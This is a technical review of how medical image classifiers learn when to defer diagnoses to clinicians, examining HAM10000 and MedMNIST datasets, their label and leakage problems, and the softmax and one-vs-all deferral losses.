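The labels for 3,704 images, all of moles, are based on follow-up. A lesion qualified if it had not changed over three visits or over a year and a half, and Kittler alone judged whether it had changed. Another 902 images have a consensus label, which means that Tschandl and Kittler independently gave the same unequivocal benign diagnosis. The labels for the remaining 69 are based on confocal microscopy, which images living skin in nearly enough detail to show single cells. It confirmed some benign keratoses on the face.

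These three methods supported only benign diagnoses, so every melanoma and basal cell carcinoma in the set was confirmed by pathology. Any doubt about the labels therefore concerns the benign classes. For example, a slow-growing melanoma could in principle pass the follow-up test and be labelled a mole.

The strength of the evidence also varies by source, and so does the mix of diagnoses.

| Source | Images | Moles | Melanomas | Confirmed by pathology |
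|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queensland practice | 2,259 | 803 | 342 | 100% |
| Vienna, scanned film slides | 439 | 350 | 67 | 100% |
| Vienna, digital photographs since 2005 | 3,363 | 1,832 | 680 | 77.1% |
| Vienna, mole-monitoring system | 3,954 | 3,720 | 24 | 1.2% |

The monitoring system supplied more than half of the mole images but only 2% of the melanoma images. A network that recognised the system's images by their colour or sharpness could label them all "mole" and be right 94% of the time, without using any features of the lesion. Tschandl and colleagues cropped the images to a common size and corrected the colour of some, which should make the sources harder to tell apart but may not hide them completely. Queensland supplied 295 of the 327 images of actinic keratosis and Bowen's disease, so sun-damaged skin around a lesion is a clue to that diagnosis in this set.

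A rejector can learn the same clues. It might learn to keep every image from the monitoring system because the classifier is so accurate on them, but that rule would be useless in a clinic with another camera. Reporting accuracy separately for each source would help reveal this, and the published data include the source of every image.

### Always answering "mole"

Moles make up 66.9% of the images in HAM10000, so a classifier that always answers "mole" has an accuracy of 0.67, even though it misses all 1,113 melanomas and all 514 basal cell carcinomas. If both the classifier and the expert always answered "mole", system accuracy would be 0.67 at every deferral rate. The AURSAC, which is the average of system accuracy over the deferral rates, would also be 0.67. Scores on HAM10000 are therefore better compared with 0.67 than with zero.

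In their experiment on HAM10000, Verma and Nalisnick use a simulated expert that is 74% accurate, only seven percentage points better than always answering "mole".

Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracies on the separate diagnoses, shows the problem. The always-mole program gets 100% on one diagnosis and 0% on the other six, for a balanced accuracy of 14.3%. Ordinary accuracy also hides changes that matter to patients. If a new rejector raised the share of melanomas that the system identifies from 50% to 80%, overall accuracy would rise by 3.3 points, the same as if the system got an extra 5% of the moles right.

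The rare diagnoses also have too few images to measure accuracy well. Verma and Nalisnick set aside 20% of the images for testing, which would include about 23 dermatofibromas if the split preserves the proportions. If an expert correctly named 14 of them (61%), the 95% confidence interval would extend about 20 percentage points in either direction. The 60% used for training would include about 69 dermatofibromas, from which the system would have to learn both what a dermatofibroma looks like and how well the expert recognises one.

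### The same lesion in training and in testing

HAM10000 has fewer lesions than images because Tschandl and colleagues included photographs of the same lesion at different magnifications, from different angles or with different cameras. They describe this as a natural form of data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of an image so that a network learns to ignore irrelevant changes. The data file lists 7,470 distinct lesions. Of these, 5,514 appear in one image each, and the other 1,956 account for 4,501 images, or 45% of the set.

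The repeat photographs help in training, but a random split of the images can put one photograph of a lesion in the training set and another in the test set. The test then partly measures whether the network recognises a lesion it has already seen. With 60% of the images in the training set, as in Verma and Nalisnick's experiment, at least 27% of the test images (0.45 × 0.60) would be expected to show a lesion that also appears in the training set. That figure would apply to their experiment if they split the data image by image.

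DermaMNIST is a version of HAM10000 in MedMNIST, a family of medical image sets that Yang, Shi and colleagues describe in *MedMNIST v2* (2023). The standard images are 28 by 28 pixels, small enough for quick experiments on modest computers. Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh audited DermaMNIST in *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (2024) and found photographs of the same lesion on both sides of its official split. They released a corrected version that keeps all photographs of a lesion together.

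The leak can distort a deferral system's choice between classifier and clinician. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of the lesions in its training set and 75% of new ones. If 27% of the test images show lesions from the training set, it scores 79%. A dermatologist who is right on 77% of all lesions would look slightly worse than the classifier in this test but would be slightly better in a clinic, where every lesion is new. A deferral threshold set on such data would therefore send the dermatologist too few cases.

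If a simulated expert is a network trained on the same images, the leak raises the expert's score too, and the two errors may or may not partly cancel.

Splitting by lesion removes most of the problem, but two moles from the same patient may still fall on opposite sides of the split. The data file identifies lesions but not patients, and most patients in Vienna's monitoring programme had several moles. This leak is probably milder than having two photographs of one mole on opposite sides, but nobody can measure it from the published file.

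### Blood cells from one laboratory

Acevedo, Merino and colleagues (2020) published the blood-cell collection in *A dataset of microscopic peripheral blood cell images for development of automatic recognition systems*. It has 17,092 images, each centred on one cell, all from the core laboratory of the Hospital Clínic in Barcelona. The laboratory stained every smear with May Grünwald-Giemsa and photographed every cell with a CellaVision DM96 analyser. Clinical pathologists at the hospital labelled the images.

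Five of the eight classes are mature white cells: neutrophils (3,329 images), eosinophils (3,117), monocytes (1,420), basophils (1,218) and lymphocytes (1,214). The other three are immature granulocytes (2,895), white cells at an earlier stage of development; platelets (2,348), the small fragments that help blood to clot; and erythroblasts (1,551), young red cells that still have a nucleus. The classes are much closer in size than those in HAM10000. A program that labelled every image "neutrophil" would be right 19.5% of the time.

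The collection's even class sizes are artificial. It has almost equal numbers of lymphocytes and basophils, but in a healthy adult's blood, lymphocytes are often a quarter or a third of the white cells and basophils about one in a hundred. Mistakes on basophils therefore lower these scores far more than they would on an ordinary smear.

The blood came from people who had no infection, blood disease or cancer and were not taking medication. The eight classes do not include blasts, which can be a sign of leukaemia, so the collection cannot be used to measure how often a system would mistake blasts for lymphocytes.

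Strong and colleagues use BloodMNIST, the MedMNIST version of this collection. They report 11,959 training images, the same number as in BloodMNIST's training set, and call the task "Blood Cell MNIST" in the first version of their paper. BloodMNIST has another 1,712 images for validation and 3,421 for testing. Its standard images are again 28 by 28 pixels, reduced from about 360 by 363, so they lose most of the detail in the nucleus and granules that a haematologist would look at.

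Even so, BloodMNIST is easy for a network. In Yang and colleagues' benchmarks, a ResNet-18, a standard and fairly small image classifier, was right on about 96% of the test images, so a perfect expert could add at most about four percentage points. The same network scored about 73% on DermaMNIST, where a perfect expert could add about 27. If a deferral method makes a large difference on BloodMNIST across the full range of deferral rates, most of the difference probably comes from the high rates. At those rates, the system must hand experts cells that the classifier would have named correctly, and the result depends on the experts.

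### The "Liver Tumours" task

Strong and colleagues cite LiTS, the Liver Tumor Segmentation Benchmark, as the source of their liver images. LiTS contains 201 abdominal CT scans from several hospitals, and many of the patients had liver tumours. Annotators outlined the liver and each tumour so that researchers could train software to do the same. The outlines do not identify tumour types, so it is not obvious how LiTS could be used to build a tumour classifier with eleven classes.

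MedMNIST contains an eleven-class task built from LiTS. Yang and colleagues took the LiTS scans and used boxes that an earlier study had drawn around eleven body parts: the bladder, heart, liver, pancreas, spleen, and the left and right femur, kidney and lung. They cut out slices through each box and shrank them, and the classifier has to name the body part. One version, OrganAMNIST, uses axial slices, which run horizontally through the body. The first version of Strong and colleagues' paper lists a task called "Axial Organ Slices" where the later version lists "Liver Tumours".

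The number of classes, the source of the scans and the earlier name all fit OrganAMNIST rather than a tumour-diagnosis dataset. The later name seems to come from the title of the source collection.

The difference changes what counts as a correct answer. The correct label is "liver" for both a slice through a healthy liver and a slice through a liver with a large tumour. A classifier that labels the second slice "liver" is scored as fully correct, although the tumour is the only thing in the image that a radiologist would need to report.

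This task tests whether a deferral method can learn which expert is reliable on which labels, using greyscale CT slices and eleven labels. It is a fair test of the algorithm and usefully complements the skin and blood-cell sets because the images look so different. But the scores don't measure how well radiologists find or classify liver tumours, or whether deferral would help them. Hospitals don't need radiologists to confirm that an image shows a spleen, and any radiologist who could see the whole scan would name these organs almost without error. An "expert" who confuses the pancreas with the bladder is therefore unlike anyone who might receive the cases.

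OrganAMNIST also has fewer independent cases than its size suggests. Its nearly 59,000 images come from 201 scans, almost 300 per scan. Yang and colleagues kept the 70 scans of the LiTS test set for testing, which avoids the leak found in DermaMNIST. But the roughly 17,800 test images still come from only 70 scans, and neighbouring slices of the same kidney look nearly alike. A confidence interval that treated each image as an independent case would be much too narrow.

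Deferral on real liver tumours would probably have to work on parts of an image, because the useful output is an outline. *DeferredSeg* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a method of this kind for medical images in general. The network predicts an outline and, for each pixel, selects either its own prediction or an expert's. An extra training term favours assigning neighbouring pixels to the same predictor, so that the expert receives connected regions to correct instead of scattered dots.

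### No clinician's answers

Training a deferral system in the usual way requires the image, the true label and the expert's answer for each case. HAM10000, the Barcelona blood cells and the organ slices include images and true labels, but not the separate answers of the dermatologists, haematologists or radiologists to whom a system would send cases.

Doctors produced many of the labels, but these labels cannot also measure doctors' accuracy because they define the correct answer. In HAM10000, Tschandl and colleagues kept a consensus label only when both dermatologists agreed, and then treated it as the truth. Anyone who used those 902 labels as a record of dermatologists' performance would find no errors. The pathologists' decision also defines the correct answer in the blood-cell collection, which does not show how often one of them would have disagreed. Tschandl and colleagues planned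 to use HAM10000 to measure how well human experts diagnose, but the published set contains no readings for that purpose.

Outlining tasks sometimes have better data because clinicians have already annotated the images. Tian and colleagues use such annotations in some experiments and artificial ones in others. The mistakes in the clinicians' annotations are human ones, although the clinicians were marking images for a data set and did not know that a system would later treat their work as the answer to a deferred case.

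For the skin, blood-cell and organ tasks, researchers write programs to supply m. Verma and Nalisnick simulate a dermatologist with a second neural network. To imitate a doctor who knows more than the image shows, they give it the photograph and data about the case, including the patient's age and gender and the "diagnosis type of the lesion". This last item may be the method used to confirm the diagnosis, which the HAM10000 file records for every image. If so, it reveals many of the diagnoses, and a real dermatologist would not have it when a patient walks in. Only moles have "follow-up" as their method, so an expert who sees that word can correctly classify 3,704 of the 10,015 images without looking at them.

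## How is a model trained to defer to one dermatologist on HAM10000?

The two main approaches are learning to defer, which trains on the dermatologist's answers, and uncertainty-based deferral, which needs nothing from the dermatologist during training. Learning to defer has the better theory, and its estimates of the expert's errors have improved a lot since the first version, but its best-known test on HAM10000 showed no clear gain in accuracy over simpler methods. No dermatologist took part in the HAM10000 experiments described below, where the "expert" was either an assumed accuracy or a second neural network.

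### Referring the images the classifier is unsure about

Mobiny, Singh and Nguyen (2019), in *Risk-Aware Machine Learning Classifier for Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, measured uncertainty with dropout. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units on each pass, so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. Normally all the units stay on once training is over. Mobiny and colleagues left dropout running and put each photograph through the network ten times. Different units were off each time, so the ten sets of probabilities differed, and their average gave the final probability p_k for each diagnosis k. The uncertainty is the entropy of those averages:

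H = −Σ p_k · log p_k

H is zero when one diagnosis has a probability of 1, and it is largest when all seven are equally likely. Repeating the passes can reveal uncertainty that doesn't show in a single pass. If half the passes give "mole" a probability of 0.9 and the other half give "melanoma" 0.9, each pass strongly favors one diagnosis, but the average probabilities of the two are nearly equal, so H is high.

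The classifier was a DenseNet-169, a standard image network. Mobiny and colleagues kept all photographs of a lesion in the same set, either training or test, which avoids the leak described earlier. Averaging the passes raised accuracy from 81.35% to 83.59% before any referral. When they then referred the most uncertain 25% of images, the classifier was right on 90% of the rest, and referring 40% raised this to 95%.

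The combined accuracy of the classifier and a dermatologist was estimated by assuming that the dermatologist had a fixed accuracy between 60% and 80%, a range taken from earlier studies. With a dermatologist who was 80% accurate, referring about 35% of the images brought the estimated overall accuracy to almost 90%.

That gain depends heavily on the assumption that the dermatologist is right 80% of the time. Judging by the figures for deferral rates of 25% and 40%, a classifier that defers on 35 of 100 images is right on roughly 93% of the 65 it keeps, or about 60. Working alone, it is right on about 84 of all 100, so it would have been right on about 23 of the 35 it refers, or 66%. A dermatologist who is right on 80% of those 35 clearly improves the result, but one who is right on 60% makes it worse, and Mobiny and colleagues did find that the network alone beat a team with a beginner of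 that accuracy. They acknowledge that the referred images may be harder for dermatologists too. If the 80% dermatologist dropped to 66% on them, the whole benefit would disappear.

Referral improved accuracy on the remaining images for five of the seven diagnoses, but not for melanoma or dermatofibroma. For those two, the network's uncertainty was not significantly higher when it was wrong than when it was right. The test set held only about 23 dermatofibromas, so that result could easily be chance, but it held over 200 melanomas. The melanoma result is more worrying because a clinic would most want referral to catch mistakes on that diagnosis. Stanford AI Lab reports more generally that letting a model abstain when it is uncertain reliably raises average accuracy, but can fail to improve accuracy on some groups, or even lower it.

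The accuracies are now mostly of historical interest because the network is a 2019 model. Researchers are still working on the problem with rare diagnoses. *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) studies it on a version of HAM10000 with one photograph per lesion.

### When a missed cancer costs more

Entropy is the same for a close call between two harmless growths as for an equally close call between a mole and a melanoma. A referral rule can instead use expected losses. It groups the diagnoses into benign and malignant, and assigns a loss of 1 to a false alarm, C to a missed cancer and θ to a referral. If p is the probability that a lesion is malignant, answering "benign" has an expected loss of C · p, and answering "malignant" has an expected loss of 1 − p. The system should refer the lesion when both are greater than θ.

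Suppose θ is 0.3. If the system weights a missed cancer the same as a false alarm, it refers lesions with a 30% to 70% chance of malignancy. If it weights a missed cancer ten times as heavily, it refers those between 3% and 70%. A lesion with a 5% chance of malignancy then goes to the dermatologist, even though by entropy it is one of the more certain cases.

In 2021, researchers tested this rule on photographs from the ISIC 2019 challenge, a larger collection that includes HAM10000. They started with SelectiveNet, a network that learns a separate score for choosing which images to answer, and replaced that score with expected penalties after training. With equal penalties, the change made almost no difference. When the penalty for a missed cancer was 10 or 50 times that for a false alarm, the change lowered the average penalty per answered image by about 0.1, provided the network answered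 fewer than about 80% of the images. The dermatologists they consulted thought the tenfold penalty was reasonable. The extra training for selection still helped, even though the researchers discarded the resulting score. Penalties were higher on types of lesion missing from the training data.

The rule depends on small probabilities being accurate. With a tenfold cost and θ at 0.3, a lesson with a 2% chance of malignancy stays with the classifier and one with a 4% chance goes to the dermatologist. Temperature scaling is a common way to improve calibration. It divides all the network's scores by one constant before turning them into probabilities. In the 2021 tests with unequal costs, it lowered costs when the network answered few images but raised them when it answered most. McKenna and Carse (2024), in *Calibrating Where It Matters*, modify temperature scaling to focus on the probabilities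 at which a decision is likely to change. They also point out that the costs are usually unknown at training time, so it makes sense to produce well-calibrated probabilities first and let each clinic apply its own weights.

### A rejector that uses an ensemble's uncertainty

A threshold on uncertainty can also fail completely. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2021), in *Incorporating Uncertainty in Learning to Defer Algorithms for Safe Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, trained 50 copies of a diagnostic network from different random starting points and measured uncertainty by how evenly their diagnoses were split. On two chest X-ray tasks, all 50 copies agreed on every patient, even though some diagnoses were wrong. The measure was therefore zero for every patient and couldn't be used to select anyone for referral.

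Liu and colleagues instead fed the 50 probabilities and two measures of uncertainty into a small second network that outputs either a diagnosis or "defer". They suggest that this network can use information from a single outlying copy, which a threshold on the overall split would miss.

They compared it with a learned system without the uncertainty information, using the F1 score on the patients each system did not defer. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of positive diagnoses that are correct. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), the new system reached an F1 of 0.96 by deferring 36% of patients, while the comparison system had to defer 69%. For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), the new system deferred 51% and the comparison system 75% at an F1 of 0.84. These are large reductions in deferral, but the comparison system used one network instead of 50, so part of the reduction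 may come from having more networks.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on medical records and X-rays, not skin lesions. They had no clinicians' answers, so they penalized every deferral equally and calculated overall scores as if the clinician got every deferred case right. The rejector therefore learns where the classifier is weak without learning anything about the clinician who receives the cases.

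### Treating "defer" as an eighth answer

Learning when to defer to one dermatologist requires that dermatologist's answer, m, for each training image. Training can't minimise the system loss directly, because it changes the network in small steps and the loss, a count of errors, changes only in jumps. Cao, Mozannar and colleagues note that minimising it exactly is NP-hard even in simple settings, meaning that no efficient method is known (*In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, 2023).

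Mozannar and Sontag replaced the count with a smooth surrogate loss. On HAM10000, their network would have eight scores, g₁ to g₇ for the diagnoses and g_defer for deferral. The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_j = exp(g_j) / Σ exp(g_i), where the sum includes "defer"

The surrogate loss for an image with true diagnosis y is

L = −log p_y − 1{m = y} · log p_defer

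The first term is the usual classification loss. It applies to every image and is small when the network gives the true diagnosis a high output. The second term applies only when the expert was right, and it is small when the deferral output is high. If the expert was wrong, only the first term remains, and the network can reduce it by moving output from "defer" to the true diagnosis. If the expert was right, the first term favours a high p_y and the second a high p_defer, but the two outputs cannot sum to more than 1.

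To see where this pull settles, take one photograph and average the loss over the diagnoses the lesion might have and the answers the expert might give. Let η_k be the probability that the diagnosis is k, and let s be the probability that the expert is right. The average loss is

−Σ η_k · log p_k − s · log p_defer

This has the form −Σ w_j · log p_j, where the w_j are fixed weights and the p_j must add up to 1. At the minimum, the ratio w_j / p_j is the same for every j (the method of Lagrange multipliers gives this), so each output is proportional to its weight. The weights η_k add up to 1, and s brings the total to 1 + s. The best outputs are therefore

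p_k = η_k / (1 + s) and p_defer = s / (1 + s)

The outputs all have the same denominator, so p_defer is the largest exactly when s is greater than every η_k. A system that picks the largest output therefore follows the optimal rule. In the earlier example, the lesion's three possible diagnoses had probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the dermatologist was right with probability 0.72. Dividing each by 1.72 gives outputs of 0.35, 0.17 and 0.06 for the diagnoses and 0.42 for deferral, so the system defers.

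### What consistency guarantees

A surrogate loss is consistent if whatever minimises it also minimises the real error rate. The derivation above shows this for Mozannar and Sontag's loss, assuming the network can produce the best outputs for every image separately. In practice, a network with limited capacity learns from a limited number of photographs, about 6,000 in the HAM10000 experiment below, and training may stop well short of the minimum. We can therefore infer little from consistency about how close a particular system gets to the lowest possible error rate.

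The training target is the plain error rate, which gives no extra weight to a missed melanoma. The target is also specific to the expert who supplied the training answers.

An older method, which is also consistent, trains the classifier alone, trains a second model to predict whether the expert will be right, and defers when the second model is more confident than the classifier. Mozannar and Sontag object that the classifier then can't adapt to the expert. In their toy example, the classifier can only draw a straight line, and there are two groups of patients. The expert is always right on the larger group, which no straight line can sort correctly. A classifier trained to fit both groups is likely to do badly on both. With joint training, the classifier can fit the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. Modern image networks are far more flexible than a straight line, but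 HAM10000 has so few images of some diagnoses that a similar trade-off could still arise.

To encourage this division of labour, Mozannar and Sontag multiply the first term by a weight α for images that the expert gets right. With α below 1, errors in classifying those images count less in training. Tuning α gave better results than fixing it at 1, but Verma and Nalisnick point out that the loss is provably consistent only when α is 1.

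### Why the estimates can exceed 100%

Rearranging the formula for the deferral output gives an estimate of the expert's chance of being right:

s = p_defer / (1 − p_defer)

A deferral output of 0.42 correctly gives an estimated probability of 0.72 that the expert is right. An output of 0.50 gives 1, and an output of 0.60 gives 1.5, which is impossible for a probability. The ideal deferral output never exceeds 0.50, but softmax allows values up to 1, and deep networks tend to be overconfident.

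Verma and Nalisnick tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Their simulated expert was right 75% of the time on five of the ten classes and 20% of the time on the others. The estimate of the expert's accuracy was above 1 for 39.4% of the test images. Capping those estimates at 1 doesn't solve the problem, because an estimate of 1 still means that the expert can't be wrong. With the cap, the estimated accuracy differed from the expert's actual accuracy by an average of 7.58 percentage points.

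The system routes each image by comparing outputs, and a deferral output above 0.50 is always the largest, so an impossible probability estimate doesn't by itself misroute an image. The estimate matters when someone uses the probability itself, for instance to factor in the cost of a consultation or to tell a clinic how many referred lesions the dermatologist is likely to misdiagnose.

### Asking separate yes-or-no questions

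Verma and Nalisnick repaired the estimate by giving each score its own yes-or-no question. Seven of the questions ask whether the lesion has a particular diagnosis, and the eighth asks whether the expert is right. This is a one-vs-all loss. With ℓ(g) = log(1 + exp(−g)), which is small when g is large and positive, the loss for one image is

L = ℓ(g_y) + Σ ℓ(−g_k) + 1{m = y} · ℓ(g_defer) + 1{m ≠ y} · ℓ(−g_defer)

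where the sum covers the six wrong diagnoses. The first two terms raise the score of the true diagnosis and lower the others. The last two raise the deferral score when the expert was right and lower it when the expert was wrong, so the network learns from the expert's mistakes directly.

The function q = 1 / (1 + exp(−g)) turns each score into a probability, which always lies between 0 and 1. The deferral part of the loss, averaged over the expert's possible answers, is s · ℓ(g_defer) + (1 − s) · ℓ(−g_defer), where s is the expert's chance of being right. Its slope with respect to g_defer is q − s, so the deferral probability equals s at the minimum. Each diagnosis probability likewise equals η_k. Because q rises with g, picking the largest score again gives the optimal rule, and the loss is consistent.

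On the CIFAR-10 test, the average gap fell from 7.58 to 3.01 percentage points. But because the network computes the seven diagnosis probabilities separately, they need not add up to 1, and Verma and Nalisnick treat only the highest as meaningful. They also warn that one-vs-all classifiers may do worse when data are scarce or the classes are very uneven in size, both of which are true of HAM10000.

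### The test on HAM10000

Verma and Nalisnick split the HAM10000 images 60/20/20 into training, validation and test sets. The classifier was a ResNet34, a fairly small image network pretrained on other photographs. The simulated expert was an MLP-Mixer, another type of network, and was given the metadata as well as the images. The expert's overall accuracy was 74%, but it varied widely by diagnosis.

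| True diagnosis | Simulated expert right |
|---|---|
| Mole | 95% |
| Vascular lesion | 48% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 45% |
| Actinic keratosis or Bowen's disease | 39% |
| Benign keratosis | 37% |
| Melanoma | 21% |
| Dermatofibroma | 6% |

Verma and Nalisnick call this a valid simulation of an expert who is good at some classes. But the simulated expert misses four in five melanomas, so it seems unrealistic as a dermatologist.

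The expert's predicted error was distributed more like its true error with the one-vs-all loss than with the softmax loss. The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, which measures how far one has to shift to match the other, averaged 8.02 for the one-vs-all loss and 26.72 for the softmax loss over six training runs. The spread between runs was below 2 for both losses, so random variation in training does not explain the difference.

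However, this measure compares the two distributions as wholes. Suppose the expert's true risk of error is 10% on half the lesions and 50% on the other half. A system that swapped the two risks would have a distance of zero but be wrong about every lesion. The HAM10000 result therefore shows that the overall level and spread of the predicted risks improved, but not that the system predicts the right risk for each lesion.

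A well-calibrated system can also misjudge the expert on particular kinds of lesion. If it put this expert's chance of being right at 74% for every image, it would be perfectly calibrated, because the expert is right on 74% of them, but it would be badly wrong about melanomas. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* proves more generally that the rejector has to be calibrated finely enough to distinguish cases where the human is better than the model from cases where the model is better. The calibration has to be finer when the human is more skilled.

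Verma and Nalisnick compared the accuracy of their one-vs-all loss with that of the softmax loss and three other methods, including uncertainty-based deferral with temperature scaling. They tested various limits on the share of cases the system could defer. The one-vs-all system did better than the others on galaxy images and hate speech, but was only competitive with them on HAM10000. There, better estimates of the expert's error did not clearly improve diagnosis, perhaps because the expert was too weak on most lesions to add much.

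Even a perfect estimate can lead to a bad referral with an expert like this. If 100 lesions are each equally likely to be a mole or a melanoma, and the expert's usual accuracies apply, the expert will be right on 95% of the moles and 21% of the melanomas, or 58% overall. That beats the classifier's 50%, so the optimal rule sends all 100 lesions to the expert, who misses about 40 of the 50 melanomas. If the classifier instead called all 100 lesions melanoma, it would make 50 errors rather than 42 but miss no cancers.

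### How a misjudged expert gets the wrong lesions

If the estimate of the dermatologist's skill is wrong, deferral can do worse than either the classifier or the dermatologist alone, even by the plain error rate. Suppose a clinic has 200 lesions, 100 of a kind the classifier handles well and 100 of a kind the dermatologist handles better. The system uses the softmax loss, and its outputs are slightly off after training.

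| | First 100 lesions | Second 100 lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | 80 | 60 |
| Dermatologist right | 70 | 75 |
| Ideal outputs, top diagnosis and deferral | 0.47 and 0.41 | 0.34 and 0.43 |
| Actual outputs, top diagnosis and deferral | 0.42 and 0.47 | 0.38 and 0.36 |
| Implied accuracy of the dermatologist | 89% | 56% |

With the ideal outputs, the system keeps the first 100 lesions and defers the second 100, and gets 80 + 75 = 155 right. With the actual outputs, it does the reverse and gets 70 + 60 = 130 right. The classifier alone would get 140 right, and the dermatologist alone would get 145.

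No output in the table is off by more than 0.07, but the dermatologist's implied accuracy is off by 19 percentage points in both groups because dividing by 1 − p_defer magnifies the error. The clinic would see nothing strange, since every implied probability is below 1 and the deferral rate is 50% either way. It would find the error only by comparing the implied accuracy with the dermatologist's actual answers on each kind of lesion.

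### Later repairs and recent work

Cao and colleagues showed that the problem comes from the symmetry of Mozannar and Sontag's loss, not from softmax. The loss treats "defer" as one more class, interchangeable with the diagnoses. But the diagnosis probabilities must add up to 1, while the expert's chance of being right can be anything from 0 to 1, whatever the diagnoses are. Cao and colleagues proved that any consistent loss of this form that treats all the options alike leads to an unbounded estimate of the expert's chance of being right, even if it doesn't use softmax. One can cap the estimate, but choosing the cap requires already knowing how good the expert is.

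Their own loss applies softmax only to the diagnoses and estimates the expert's accuracy with a separate function that stays between 0 and 1. They proved that this loss is also consistent. Unlike one-vs-all, it produces diagnosis probabilities that add up to 1, so a clinic can use them to weigh a possible melanoma against the other diagnoses.

None of these losses can make up for information that the system lacks, a limit that *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* also describes. Suppose a group of lesions look alike in photographs, and the classifier is right on 80% of them. Half the patients have told the dermatologist that their lesion is changing, and the dermatologist is right on 95% of those lesions and 60% of the others. The photographs don't show which patients reported a change, so the system can learn only the dermatologist's average accuracy, 77.5%. It therefore keeps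 all the lesions and is right on 80%. Deferring only the lesions reported as changing would raise overall accuracy to 87.5%.

Researchers still model the expert in both ways. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) includes rejectors that directly predict whether the expert will be right and one that learns this indirectly through a more recent surrogate loss. It also extends deferral to experts who receive guidance from the AI.

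Deferral could have less to add when the classifier is stronger. *Morphology-guided attention networks for explainable skin cancer detection under clinical uncertainty* reports an accuracy of 99.12% on HAM10000 and suggests sending low-confidence cases to an expert. If that figure held up, the classifier would make about 18 errors on 2,000 test images, and a dermatologist could raise accuracy by less than one percentage point. But the figure is so far above the 84% that Mobiny and colleagues reached that, before relying on it, one should check whether photographs of the same lesion appeared in both the training and test sets.

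*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) leaves out single-expert methods, even as a comparison, on the grounds that systems with several experts consistently beat them. In its HAM10000 experiments, the learned methods needed each expert to label 8,000 images before the system could defer any cases. At 30 seconds an image, that would take a dermatologist about 67 hours.

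## How does a system choose among several clinicians?

With several clinicians available, a system has to decide whom to ask as well as whether to ask. Ideally, each image goes to whoever is most likely to classify it correctly, whether that is a clinician or the classifier itself. To estimate those chances, the system needs answers from each clinician to learn from, and training on many clinicians at once can weaken the classifier. In a test on HAM10000 with simulated clinicians, a method that needs about a tenth as many answers from each clinician was about as accurate as learned deferral, but it referred roughly three times as many lesions.

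### One deferral option for each clinician

Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2023), in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, extended the softmax and one-vs-all losses from one expert to any number. Write m_j for the answer of expert j. The optimal rule is then:

answer automatically if max over k of P(y = k | x) > P(m_j = y | x) for every expert j; otherwise defer to the expert with the largest P(m_j = y | x)

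As with one expert, the system takes the option with the smallest chance of error.

The network now has one deferral output per expert, so seven diagnoses and ten experts make 17 outputs. The softmax version of the loss is

L = −log p_y − Σ_j 1{m_j = y} · log p_defer,j

For each training image, the loss includes a term for every expert who was right, which pushes up the output for that expert. The one-vs-all version instead adds a separate yes-or-no prediction for each expert of whether that expert is right about the image.

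With the softmax loss, the estimate of one expert's skill depends on the outputs for all the others. If s_j is the chance that expert j is right, the estimate is

s_j = p_defer,j / (1 − Σ_i p_defer,i)

Suppose two dermatologists are right about a lesion with probabilities 0.80 and 0.50. The ideal deferral outputs are 0.35 and 0.22. If training leaves the first output too high, at 0.45, the first dermatologist's estimated chance of being right becomes an impossible 1.35. The second dermatologist's estimate also rises, from 0.50 to 0.65, although the second output hasn't changed.

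Verma and colleagues observed this on CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday photographs. One of four simulated experts always guessed at random, while the other three became steadily more accurate on half the classes. With the softmax loss, the calibration error for the guesser rose almost in step with the others' accuracy, so the system overestimated the guesser's accuracy. The one-vs-all loss kept that error low throughout.

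### Ten simulated dermatologists

HAM10000 has no individual dermatologists' answers, so Verma and colleagues simulated ten experts, starting with a pool of two and adding the others in order. They based the best experts' accuracy on an older review, which found that dermatologists using a dermatoscope were 75% to 84% accurate. The last column below combines their settings with the share of each diagnosis in HAM10000. The figure for the neural network comes from the earlier single-expert experiment, which used the same type of network.

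| Expert | Right on own speciality | Right on other lesions | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Random guesser | none | none | 14% |
| 2. Malignant lesions | 25% | 15% | 17% |
| 3. Benign lesions | 25% | 15% | 23% |
| 4. Moles | 50% | 15% | 38% |
| 5. Vascular lesions | 70% | 15% | 16% |
| 6. Melanoma | 75% | 15% | 22% |
| 7. Benign lesions | 75% | 25% | 65% |
| 8. Neural network with patient data | varies | varies | about 74% |
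| 9. Experienced dermatologist | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| 10. Experienced dermatologist | 80% | 60% | 80% |

Each of the first seven experts is less accurate than a program that always answers "mole", which would score 67%. The last two are equally skilled because their speciality covers all seven diagnoses, so the "other lesions" setting never applies.

The specialists are also much less useful than they sound. The melanoma specialist is right on 75% of melanomas and 15% of everything else, so their chance of being right about a lesion is 0.15 + 0.60 × P(melanoma). For the lesion in the earlier example, with a 30% chance of melanoma, that is 0.33, against 0.60 for the classifier's answer of "mole". The specialist's chance exceeds the classifier's top probability only when that top probability is below 37.5%. Someone who recognises melanomas but misdiagnoses 85% of other lesions can't help a clinic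 much in deciding whether a lesion is a melanoma.

Ideally, accuracy would never fall as the pool grew, since a system can ignore experts who don't help. With the one-vs-all loss, accuracy on HAM10000 never fell below that of the classifier working alone. It did with an older method that learns a weight for each team member and, more worryingly, with the softmax loss, even though that loss is provably consistent. The one-vs-all loss also had the lowest calibration error. Verma and colleagues plot these results over three training runs without stating the values, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

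### Asking a group instead of one clinician

When second opinions are easy to get, the system could ask several clinicians and take a majority vote. Verma and colleagues choose the group with conformal prediction, a method that uses held-out cases to build sets with a guaranteed chance of including the right item. They aim for a group that includes the best expert for the image at least 90% of the time.

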